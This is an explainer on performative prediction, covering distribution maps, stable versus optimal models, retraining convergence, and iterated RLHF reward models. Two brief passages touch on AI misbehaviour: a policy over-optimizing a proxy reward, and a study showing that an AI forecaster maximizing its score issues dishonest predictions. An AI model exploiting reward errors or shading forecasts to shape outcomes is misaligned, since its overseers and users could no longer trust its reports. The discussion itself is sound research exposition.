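# Performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning: models that change the data they are later trained on

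## What does it mean for a deployed model to change its own future training data?

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes their future data. Performative reinforcement learning extends the idea to systems that choose actions and thereby alter the rewards and dynamics of their environment. Both developed in the 2020s, but they build on the much older observation that people react to forecasts about themselves, and that their reaction can determine whether the forecast comes true.

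*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual example, a bank whose model rates an applicant as a high default risk. The bank responds with a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and the applicant more likely to default. To illustrate the effect on training data with invented numbers, suppose a group of applicants defaults 10% of the time at the standard rate, and a model trained on those records forecasts 10%. The bank then adds a surcharge that grows with the forecast, so that each percentage point of forecast risk adds 0.3 points of actual risk. Now 13% of the group default. The bank retrains on the new records, the forecast rises to 13%, the surcharge rises with it, and the default rate in the next batch of records is 13.9%. Each version of the model fits its own training records perfectly but underestimates defaults among the next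 borrowers, because they pay a higher rate than the borrowers in those records did.

The bank could try to fix this by giving the model the interest rate as an input. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) suggests that this might work, but that it would not address a second effect. Customers who learn what the bank looks at may change their payment habits to get a better score, and then the old correlation between habits and defaults no longer holds.

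A forecast can also make itself wrong. Suppose a navigation service predicts that a small country road will be the fastest way home after a concert, and so many drivers take it that it jams and is no longer the fastest. Researchers call this kind of forecast self-negating, and one like the bank's self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted can trigger follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A model that forecasts death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The mortality model is harder to evaluate from its record, because its forecast will appear accurate.

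### Fixed data and shifting data

Ordinary supervised learning leaves no room for any of this. Write $z=(x,y)$ for one data point, with features $x$ (an applicant's income and payment history, say) and an outcome $y$ (default or no default). A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on $z$. Risk minimization picks the parameters with the smallest average loss over a distribution $D$:

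$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

This assumes that $D$ does not depend on $\theta$. The assumption holds for a model that sorts photographs of galaxies, since the galaxies look the same whatever the model outputs, but it fails for the bank.

When live data depart from the training data, practitioners speak of distribution shift, and their usual answer is to retrain on newer data. Sometimes the cause lies outside the model. Fybish and Susnjak give the ageing of a hospital's patient population as an example. Sometimes the cause is the model's own use: a triage system, once patients know about it, may change who turns up and when. (In the triage case only the mix of patients changes, while the link between symptoms and illness stays put. In the readmission case the link itself changes, because patients with the same features now have a different outcome.)

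Retraining lets a model catch up with changes it didn't cause, such as patients getting older. But when the deployed model itself changes the data, deploying the retrained model changes the data again.

Most real systems have some of both. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time $t$ as a blend,

$$D_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t,$$

where $D(\theta)$ is the part that responds to the model, $P_t$ is the part that drifts for outside reasons, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. At $\alpha_t=1$ the model has no influence at all, and at $\alpha_t=0$ the model accounts for all of the shift. A bank that watches defaults climb during a recession sees only the blend. The default rate alone will not tell it how much of the rise its own surcharges caused.

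### The distribution map

The term $D(\theta)$ in that formula is the central device of the field. Perdomo and colleagues call it the distribution map: a function that takes the parameters of a model and returns the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which the map is constant. In general the same $\theta$ now does two jobs, since it makes the predictions and also selects the data on which those predictions count. A model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces is its performative risk,

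$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Because $\theta$ determines the model's predictions and also influences the data, "the best model" can mean either a performatively stable model, which is the best one for the data it induces, or a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest performative risk of all.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that readers who know causal inference treat $D(\theta)$ as the data distribution that results from an intervention setting the parameters to $\theta$. This differs from the data that happened to accompany $\theta$ in the past. Suppose the bank used a strict model during a recession and a lenient one during a boom. Anyone comparing the two sets of records would blame the strict model for defaults that the recession caused. The distribution map describes the data each model would produce with everything else held equal. The bank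 does not normally know this map, but it can deploy one model at a time and observe the resulting data.

The basic framework also makes the strong assumption that deploying the same model at two different times yields the same distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call such a map stateless, because the distribution depends only on the current model and not on what came before. Taken literally, this is false of most populations. Applicants whom last year's model pushed into expensive loans are poorer this year, and some of them have learned how the scoring works, so the same model redeployed would meet different people. The assumption also ignores the time people need to adjust. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic settles within hours of a new recommendation, whereas borrowers may take years. They describe an extension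 by Brown and colleagues that replaces the assumption with a transition map $\mathrm{Tr}(\theta,Q)$, which gives the next distribution from the deployed model $\theta$ and the previous distribution $Q$.

Researchers seem to know very little about any actual distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues are aware of no dataset that records one from real deployments. Such a dataset would cover only the models that somebody had tried, it would tie later users to the same model architecture, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. Experiments in the field therefore use either fully synthetic data or a real, static dataset to which the researchers add a response of their own design. The lack of such data does not mean that the effects are small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, holds that in real settings a model's influence on its data is a first-order matter, not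 a mere approximation error. But a theorem about $D(\theta)$ assumes a particular response, and whether borrowers or drivers respond that way is a separate empirical question.

### Where the idea came from

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin called an utterance performative when saying it does something, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Economists already knew of the problem. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because people would react to an authoritative published forecast in ways that made it wrong. Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, illustrated it with a fictitious bank run.

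In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered Morgenstern. Let $R(p)$ be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast $p$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal where outcome equals forecast, and a forecast at that point comes true even though everybody has heard it. For the invented bank above, $R(p)=0.10+0.3p$, and this point is at about 14.3%. The argument shows that such a forecast exists but, as Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, does not give an efficient way to find one.

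Sociologists came to the subject through finance. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, studied the Chicago Board Options Exchange and concluded that option pricing theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and traders used it in arbitrage, not because it discovered existing price patterns. MacKenzie later distinguished effective performativity, where a model changes behaviour, from Barnesian performativity, where a model makes the world more like itself. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) applies this distinction to deployed learning systems. In these terms, the bank's forecast is Barnesian, while the route forecast is only effective. The distribution map covers both because its definition does not restrict the direction of the change.

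The closest precursor to performative prediction in computer science is strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents would soon buy books just to raise it. The paper models this as a game in which the school publishes a classifier and each applicant may then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth $+1$ and rejection $-1$, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected changes their features to gain acceptance only if this costs less than 2. The game defines a distribution map in which the classifier affects the children's features but not their actual ability.

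Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt stated the general problem in terms of risk minimization in the paper cited above, first released in 2020. Their framework includes strategic classification as a special case, but replaces its explicit cost function with a bound on how far the data can move when the model changes. The literature has since grown quickly. Fybish and Susnjak searched three databases in May 2025, got 724 results, and included 84 works in their review. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most papers in this literature are about performative stability, and only a few are about finding performative optima.

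### Reward models and rounds of human feedback

Hardt lists chatbots and AI assistants among the systems that people react to, along with credit scores and election polls. Developers train chatbots and assistants partly on human judgements of the models' own answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$: the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then the policy produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. To turn many such comparisons into a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

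$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The formula also has no term for who is judging or when they judge.

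A reward model is a network, usually itself a language model with a single number as its output, that developers fit to the comparisons. Training minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the response that the person chose and $y_r$ the one that the person rejected. The fitted reward model then serves as the target for the policy, which reinforcement learning adjusts to maximize

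$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the policy matches a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage, and grows as the two part ways. The KL coefficient $\tau$ (many papers write $\beta$) sets the price of moving: a small $\tau$ lets the policy go far in pursuit of reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that pushes hard enough on a proxy will find its errors.

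Developers can then repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses. From the second round on, the reward model's training data depend on a policy that the previous reward model helped to produce. That policy generates the responses being compared, and it may also affect who uses it and how those people judge the responses.

Collecting new labels on the current policy's output is nearly as old as RLHF for language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains that a reward model trained on the original policy's samples becomes unreliable once the policy writes very differently. In the online version of the experiment, the researchers therefore kept labeling the current policy's output and retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit. The new labels were important for summarization, but not for simpler style tasks. *Training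 a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced the name "iterated online RLHF" for a slower cycle in which crowdworkers compare responses from the best policy so far. This added many more high-quality responses to the data, but the researchers worried that RLHF makes a policy's output less varied, which would narrow the data from later rounds.

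*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production systems rarely run the pipeline only once. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that modern recipes have more training stages, though the developers of the leading models have not released full details. Human comparisons now supply only part of the training signal. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has grown quickly since 2024, scores answers such as sums or code by checking them, without a human judge.

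## What is the difference between a performatively stable model and a performatively optimal one?

Once the bank's forecast reaches about 14.3%, it matches the default rate, and retraining no longer changes it. No other forecast fits the resulting records better. But a different forecast would have produced different records, and the bank's errors on those might have been smaller.

To keep these two comparisons apart, Perdomo and colleagues separate the model that generates the data from the model that is scored on it. Their decoupled performative risk is

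$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta'),$$

the expected loss of $\theta'$ on the data that results from deploying $\theta$. (Some later papers write the two arguments in the opposite order, among them Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*.) If both arguments are the same model, this is the performative risk, $PR(\theta)=\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$. The two notions of a best model are then

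$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{PS},\theta')\quad\text{(stable)},\qquad \theta_{PO}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)\quad\text{(optimal)}.$$

A performatively stable model has the lowest risk when all candidates are scored on the data that results from deploying it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that its own deployment would produce. An optimal model's performative risk is therefore never higher than a stable model's. If the distribution map is constant, so that deployment doesn't change the data, both definitions reduce to ordinary risk minimization.

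Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that we can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data, fitting the best model to that data and seeing whether the new model does any better on it. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because no other model does better on the data it produces. To check whether a model is optimal, we have to compare it with every other model, judging each on the data it would produce itself. We can't observe that data for another model without deploying it or knowing the distribution map.

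### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the outcome $Y$ is 0 or 1. The forecaster uses the model $f_\theta(X)=\tfrac12+\theta X$ as the predicted chance that $Y=1$ and pays the squared error $(Y-f_\theta(X))^2$. The actual chance is

$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X.$$

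$\mu$ measures how strongly the feature would predict the outcome if the forecast had no influence, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the outcome follows the forecast. If both are 0.2, a forecaster who ignored the influence would choose $\theta=\mu=0.2$, which would be the right answer if $\varepsilon$ were 0.

Suppose the forecaster deploys $\phi$ and scores $\theta$ on the result. The chance of $Y=1$ is $\tfrac12+cX$ with $c=\mu+\varepsilon\phi$. The expected squared error of any forecast is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, and since $X^2=1$ this gives

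$$\mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\theta)=\big(\tfrac14-c^2\big)+(\theta-c)^2=\tfrac14-2c\,\theta+\theta^2.$$

With $\phi$ fixed, the best choice is $\theta=c=\mu+\varepsilon\phi$. A stable model must be its own best choice, so $\theta=\mu+\varepsilon\theta$, which gives

$$\theta_{PS}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}=0.25.$$

For the optimum, set $\phi=\theta$ before minimizing:

$$PR(\theta)=\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2=0.25-0.4\,\theta+0.6\,\theta^2,\qquad \theta_{PO}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}=\tfrac13.$$

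The table below gives the decoupled risk for each pairing of the three models. Performative risk is on the diagonal.

| Deployed model | Score of θ = 0.2 | Score of θ = 0.25 | Score of θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 (ignores its influence) | **0.1940** | 0.1925 | 0.2011 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0.1900 | **0.1875** | 0.1944 |
| θ = 1/3 (optimal) | 0.1833 | 0.1792 | **0.1833** |

An analyst with data from the stable model ($\theta=0.25$) would estimate the loss of the optimal model ($\theta=1/3$) at 0.1944 and reject it, since the stable model's loss is 0.1875. But the optimal model's loss would be only 0.1833 if it were deployed. On data from the optimal model, the stable model appears better, with a loss of 0.1792, but switching to it raises the loss from 0.1833 to 0.1875.

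### What the optimum gives up

Consider only the cases with $X=1$. The model that ignores its influence forecasts 0.70, and the outcome occurs 74% of the time. The stable model forecasts 0.75 and the outcome occurs 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 0.833, but the outcome occurs only 76.7% of the time. (At $X=-1$ everything is mirrored, with a forecast of 0.167 and a rate of 23.3%.)

The stable model is calibrated, meaning that events it forecasts at 75% happen 75% of the time, and the optimal model is not. The optimal model still has a lower loss, because its exaggerated forecasts push the probability of the event further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The stable model's loss of 0.1875 is entirely due to the variance of the outcome. For the optimal model, the variance is only 0.1789 and miscalibration adds 0.0044, giving a total loss of 0.1833.

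Some exaggeration always lowers the loss here. If $\theta$ rises by a small amount $\delta$ from the stable model, the outcome rate moves only a fifth as far. This leaves a gap of $0.8\,\delta$, which adds $0.64\,\delta^2$ to the loss. But the variance falls by $0.1\,\delta+0.04\,\delta^2$, which is more than the added loss when $\delta$ is small. The net reduction is largest at $\delta=1/12$, which takes $\theta$ from 0.25 to 1/3.

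The bank's optimal forecast errs in the other direction, by being too low. If the bank forecasts a default rate of $p$, the actual rate is $0.10+0.3p$, and the performative risk under squared error is $0.1+0.1p+0.4p^2$. The best forecast is therefore 0%. The bank then adds no surcharge, 10% of borrowers default, and the loss is 0.10, compared with about 0.122 at the stable forecast of 14.3%. The loss does not include borrowers' welfare, and they do better under the optimum here only because the bank's errors happen to shrink when fewer people default.

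This conflict between accuracy and low loss is the normal case, according to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). The paper considers an expert paid by a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which makes honest reporting the best strategy as long as the report cannot affect the outcome. In this setting, a performatively stable report is an honest one, meaning that it matches what the expert believes after making it. The paper proves that when the report can affect the outcome, the score-maximizing report is almost never honest in this sense. The proof assumes a response drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, and it excludes reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and a linear response, the score-maximizing report was on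 average 0.10 away from the true probabilities (in Euclidean distance).

That equivalence depends on the forecaster being free to report any probability. A model with a restricted form may not match the true rates, and then stability only means that no other model of the same form fits the data better. For example, a bank that must quote one default rate to everybody can be stable when it quotes the average, even though that rate is wrong for almost every applicant.

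Calibration also doesn't guarantee a low loss. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) uses the same coin with $\mu=0$, so the feature predicts the outcome only if the forecasts depend on it. The performative risk is then $0.25+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, and the only stable model is $\theta=0$, which forecasts 50% every time. If $\varepsilon=0.6$, this perfectly calibrated model has the highest performative risk. A model with $\theta=1/2$ forecasts each outcome with certainty, is right 80% of the time, and lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.20. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the gap between a unique stable model and the optimum can be arbitrarily large, even with a well-behaved loss.

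### No stable model, or several

The coin has exactly one stable model, but other problems have none. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $(y-\theta)^2$, and the outcome is always 1 if $\theta$ is below 1/2 and always 0 otherwise. This could describe a school that gives students extra help whenever their predicted chance of graduating is below 1/2, if the help always works and nobody graduates without it. If the forecast is below 1/2, everyone graduates and the best fit to the data is 1. If it is 1/2 or higher, nobody gets help, nobody graduates, and the best fit is 0. No forecast is its own best fit, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

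An optimum still exists. The performative risk is $(1-\theta)^2$ for $\theta$ below 1/2 and $\theta^2$ from 1/2 upwards, so it is lowest at exactly $\theta=1/2$, where it equals 0.25. No student graduates under this optimal forecast. A forecast of 0.49 would lead all of them to graduate, but its risk is slightly higher, at 0.2601.

The fixed-point argument of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon does not apply here because the response jumps at 1/2. Such jumps matter in practice because institutions often act when a score crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools that graduation rates jump at the cutoff for extra help. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, the loss is convex in the parameters and continuous, and a small change in the model changes the data by at most a proportionate amount.

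Without that last condition, Farina and Perdomo still obtain a weaker kind of stability by letting the forecaster pick a model at random. If the school refits to all the outcomes it has seen instead of only the latest ones, its forecasts approach 1/2 while the outcomes keep alternating. A random draw from this sequence of models is approximately stable as a mixture, because half of the outcomes in the pooled data are 1 and no single forecast does better on such data than 1/2.

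Several stable models can exist when forecasts fulfil themselves. If the outcome falls as the forecast rises, a continuous response can meet the line where outcome equals forecast only once. To meet it repeatedly, the outcome must somewhere rise faster than the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank, after which readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is

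$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

which equals $p$ at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three forecasts are calibrated and stable. A newspaper that published 0.1 and one that published 0.9 would each find its forecast confirmed, though the bank's prospects would be very different. Retraining that starts a little below 0.6 drifts down to 0.1, and retraining that starts a little above drifts up to 0.9, so the first forecast can decide the matter.

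The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so it does not help to choose between them. The performative optimum is to announce that a run is certain, which is not one of the three stable forecasts. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, and the expected loss is only 0.054.

### Leader and follower

Game theory has names for both kinds of solution. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower responds, so a good leader anticipates the response. Strategic classification is such a game, with the institution as the leader and the applicants as followers. Perdomo and colleagues point out that its Stackelberg equilibrium, the classifier with the lowest loss once applicants have adapted to it, is the performative optimum.

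At the school that judges applicants by the number of books at home, suppose that only children whose homes started with ten or more books will do well. Acceptance is worth 2 more to a family than rejection and each book costs 0.4, so a family will buy at most four books to get in. If the school requires ten books, families that started with six to nine buy enough to get in. A school that anticipates this requires fourteen. Families with ten books then buy four more, families with nine give up, and the school makes no mistakes.

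This requirement is also stable, but only because of a tie. In the resulting data, the successful children have fourteen or more books at home and the others have nine or fewer, so a requirement of eleven would appear to work just as well. If the school lowered it to eleven, families that started with seven to nine books would again buy enough books to qualify.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. The decision-maker fits the current data without considering how a different model would change it. The optimum often depends on a commitment not to refit the model to the data it produces. In the coin example, a forecaster who deploys $\theta=1/3$ keeps the lower loss only by leaving the model alone. Refitting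 it once gives about 0.267, and further refits bring it back to 0.25.

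## When does repeated retraining settle down?

From any starting point, refitting brings the coin's forecaster to 0.25, whereas the school with the cutoff at 1/2 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Both follow the same procedure, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization: deploy a model, collect the data it induces, fit the best model to that data, and repeat. Write $G(\theta)$ for the model that retraining returns when the data come from $\theta$. Then

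$$\theta_{t+1}=G(\theta_t)=\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathrm{DPR}(\theta_t,\theta'),$$

and a stable model is one that $G$ leaves unchanged. In this idealized version, the developer sees the whole induced distribution and finds the exact best fit every time. Whether the sequence settles depends on how strongly the data respond to the model and on the shape of the loss.

### How far the data move

Perdomo and colleagues measure the response with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are pictured as heaps of sand, the distance between them is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it travels. If a bank's default rate rises from 10% to 13% and nothing else changes, 3% of the sand has to travel from outcome 0 to outcome 1, so the distance is 0.03.

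A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

$$W\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

The bank's default rate rises by 0.3 points for each point of forecast, so its $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. In the coin example, the sensitivity is 0.2, the $\varepsilon$ in the formula for the outcome. The school's map has no finite $\varepsilon$, because forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5 are almost identical but lead to opposite outcomes for everyone.

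The other two conditions concern the loss. The loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient, which gives its slope in each parameter, changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the parameters or in the data point. It is $m$-strongly convex if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as the parabola $\tfrac m2\|\theta\|^2$. Smoothness ensures that a small shift in the data changes the gradient only a little, and strong convexity ensures that this change moves the lowest point of the loss only a little. For the squared error $(y-\theta)^2$, both constants are 2.

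### The contraction theorem

Under these three conditions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any two models

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\rho\,\|\theta-\theta'\|,\qquad \rho=\frac{\varepsilon L}{m}.$$

If $\rho<1$, or equivalently $\varepsilon<m/L$, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. After $t$ rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most $\rho^t$ times the initial distance.

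In the coin example $L=m=2$, so $\rho=0.2$. A forecaster who starts at $\theta=0$ moves to 0.2 after the first refit, then to 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round shrinks the gap to 0.25 to a fifth of its previous size, exactly the rate in the theorem, so the gap is below 0.001 after four rounds. With $\rho=0.9$ and the same initial gap, getting that close could take 53 rounds, or about 13 years for a bank that retrains every quarter.

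Self-negating forecasts converge too, but from alternating sides. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, give a linear version of the route example. Suppose the trip normally takes 30 minutes, and every minute the forecast falls short of 30 adds half a minute to the drive. A forecast of 20 minutes leads to a trip of 35, a forecast of 35 to a trip of 27.5, and a forecast of 27.5 to a trip of 31.25. Retraining homes in on 30. (This stable forecast is also optimal, since the example has no randomness and a correct forecast therefore has zero loss.)

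The proof compares retraining from two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the average losses on $D(\theta)$ and $D(\theta')$, and let $a=G(\theta)$ and $b=G(\theta')$ be their respective minimizers.

1. Since $f$ is strongly convex, $f(a)\ge f(b)+(a-b)^\top\nabla f(b)+\tfrac m2\|a-b\|^2$. Since $a$ is its lowest point, also $f(b)\ge f(a)+\tfrac m2\|a-b\|^2$. Adding the two gives $(a-b)^\top\nabla f(b)\le-m\|a-b\|^2$. In words, $f$ slopes down from $b$ towards $a$, and the slope is steep if they are far apart.
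2. Since $b$ is the lowest point of $f'$, no direction from $b$ leads downhill on $f'$, so $(a-b)^\top\nabla f'(b)\ge0$.
3. The two gradients at $b$ are averages of the same function over different data. The data differ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$, and the function changes by at most $L$ per unit of data, so the gradients differ by at most $\varepsilon L\|\theta-\theta'\|$.
4. By steps 2 and 3, the slope of $f$ from $b$ towards $a$ can't be very steep: $(a-b)^\top\nabla f(b)\ge-\varepsilon L\|\theta-\theta'\|\,\|a-b\|$. Together with step 1, this gives $m\|a-b\|^2\le\varepsilon L\|\theta-\theta'\|\,\|a-b\|$. Dividing by $m\|a-b\|$ gives the theorem's inequality.

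The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. When $\rho<1$, each update is at most $\rho$ times as long as the one before, so the total distance moved is finite and the sequence of models converges. There can be at most one stable model, because retraining would move two different ones closer together, but stable models don't move when retrained.

A developer can't get below the threshold by rescaling the parameters. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a rescaling that halves $\varepsilon$ also doubles $L/m$, so $\rho$ stays the same.

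### What breaks without each condition

Strong convexity is the least obvious requirement, because ordinary convexity is enough for learning from fixed data. Perdomo and colleagues show why it isn't enough for repeated retraining, using the linear loss $\ell=Ly\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and the outcome $y$ always equals $\varepsilon$ times the deployed $\theta$. If $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the first model is $\theta=0.5$, the outcome is 0.005. The loss on the new data is then $0.005L\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta=-1$. Deploying $-1$ makes the outcome $-0.01$, so the loss now slopes downwards and the best fit is 1. Deploying 1 makes the outcome 0.01, so the next fit is $-1$ again, and retraining alternates between the two forever. A smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't prevent this, because the lowest point of a sloping line is at an end of the interval however slight the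 slope. The only stable model is $\theta=0$, where every model fits equally well.

Adding a penalty $\tfrac m2\theta^2$ to this loss fixes the problem. Each round of retraining then multiplies $\theta$ by $-\varepsilon L/m$. With $L=1$ and $m=0.1$, the sequence is 0.5, $-0.05$, 0.005, and so on towards 0.

But a penalty can also change where retraining ends up. Hardt works this out for outcomes that respond linearly to predictions. Suppose the bank's surcharge is so steep that each percentage point added to the forecast raises default risk by 1.2 points. Retraining then raises the forecast from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54% and eventually 100%. A penalty of 0.5 times the squared forecast divides each refitted forecast by 1.5, and the forecast settles at 33.3%. But at that forecast 50% of borrowers default, so the penalty keeps the forecast from climbing to 100% only by holding it well below the actual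 default rate.

Hardt's analysis also covers responses that vary between people. If the model can fit each group separately, each group's forecast converges at its own rate. With response coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 and no penalty, five rounds of retraining remove almost all of the first group's error but leave 59% of the second group's. A bank could see most of its forecasts settle while those for its most responsive borrowers are still changing.

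Smoothness matters because a kink in the loss can make the best fit jump. In the second counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is $C\max(-1,y\theta)+\tfrac m2(\theta-1)^2$ with a large weight $C$, and the outcome is again $\varepsilon\theta$. This loss is strongly convex, but with $\varepsilon=0.01$, repeated retraining from $\theta=2$ alternates between $-50$ and 2.

In the last counterexample, the loss $(y-\theta)^2$ is well-behaved, but the outcome responds too strongly to the model. Let the outcome be $y=1+\varepsilon\theta$. If $\varepsilon=1$, retraining from 0 produces 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. If $\varepsilon=1.5$, there is a stable model at $\theta=-2$, but retraining from 0 produces 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, moving further away from it each time.

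These examples prove that if any one condition is dropped and not replaced, retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle down. It can still settle down when a condition is violated, and it often does in simulations.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues built a simulator from a public credit-scoring dataset. They took 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and treated them as the whole population. Each person has ten features, scaled to unit variance. Three of these are strategic, meaning people can change them: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans.

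The bank predicts default with a penalized logistic regression. Each applicant wants a low predicted risk but loses utility $\|x'-x\|^2/(2\varepsilon)$ by changing features from $x$ to $x'$. The best response is to shift the strategic features by $-\varepsilon$ times the bank's coefficients, which does not affect whether the applicant defaults. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a coefficient of 0.5, for example, applicants lower that feature by half a standard deviation. Models with parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$ move the same applicant to points at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$ apart, so the distribution map is ε-sensitive.

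Repeated risk minimization converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, both strategic, the stable model was close to the performative optimum at small $\varepsilon$, while the models oscillated at large $\varepsilon$.

The theorem's threshold, $m/L$, was very low here. The penalty gives $m\approx0.054$ and $L$ is at least 2, so the threshold is at most about 0.027. Of the sensitivities tested, only 0.01 met the condition. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the same simulator with $\varepsilon=100$, thousands of times the threshold, and still found a stable model by retraining until convergence. The theorem has to hold for the worst response of a given size, and these applicants' response is evidently much milder. The simulation is weak evidence about real banks, though, because the researchers chose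 how applicants respond.

### Small steps and limited data

Large models are expensive to refit from scratch. Repeated gradient descent instead takes one step downhill on the current data and deploys the result:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

In the coin example with step size $\eta=0.25$, the first four models are 0, 0.1, 0.16 and 0.196. They approach the same 0.25, but more slowly. They don't approach the optimum at 1/3 because the gradient leaves out the effect of $\theta$ on the data.

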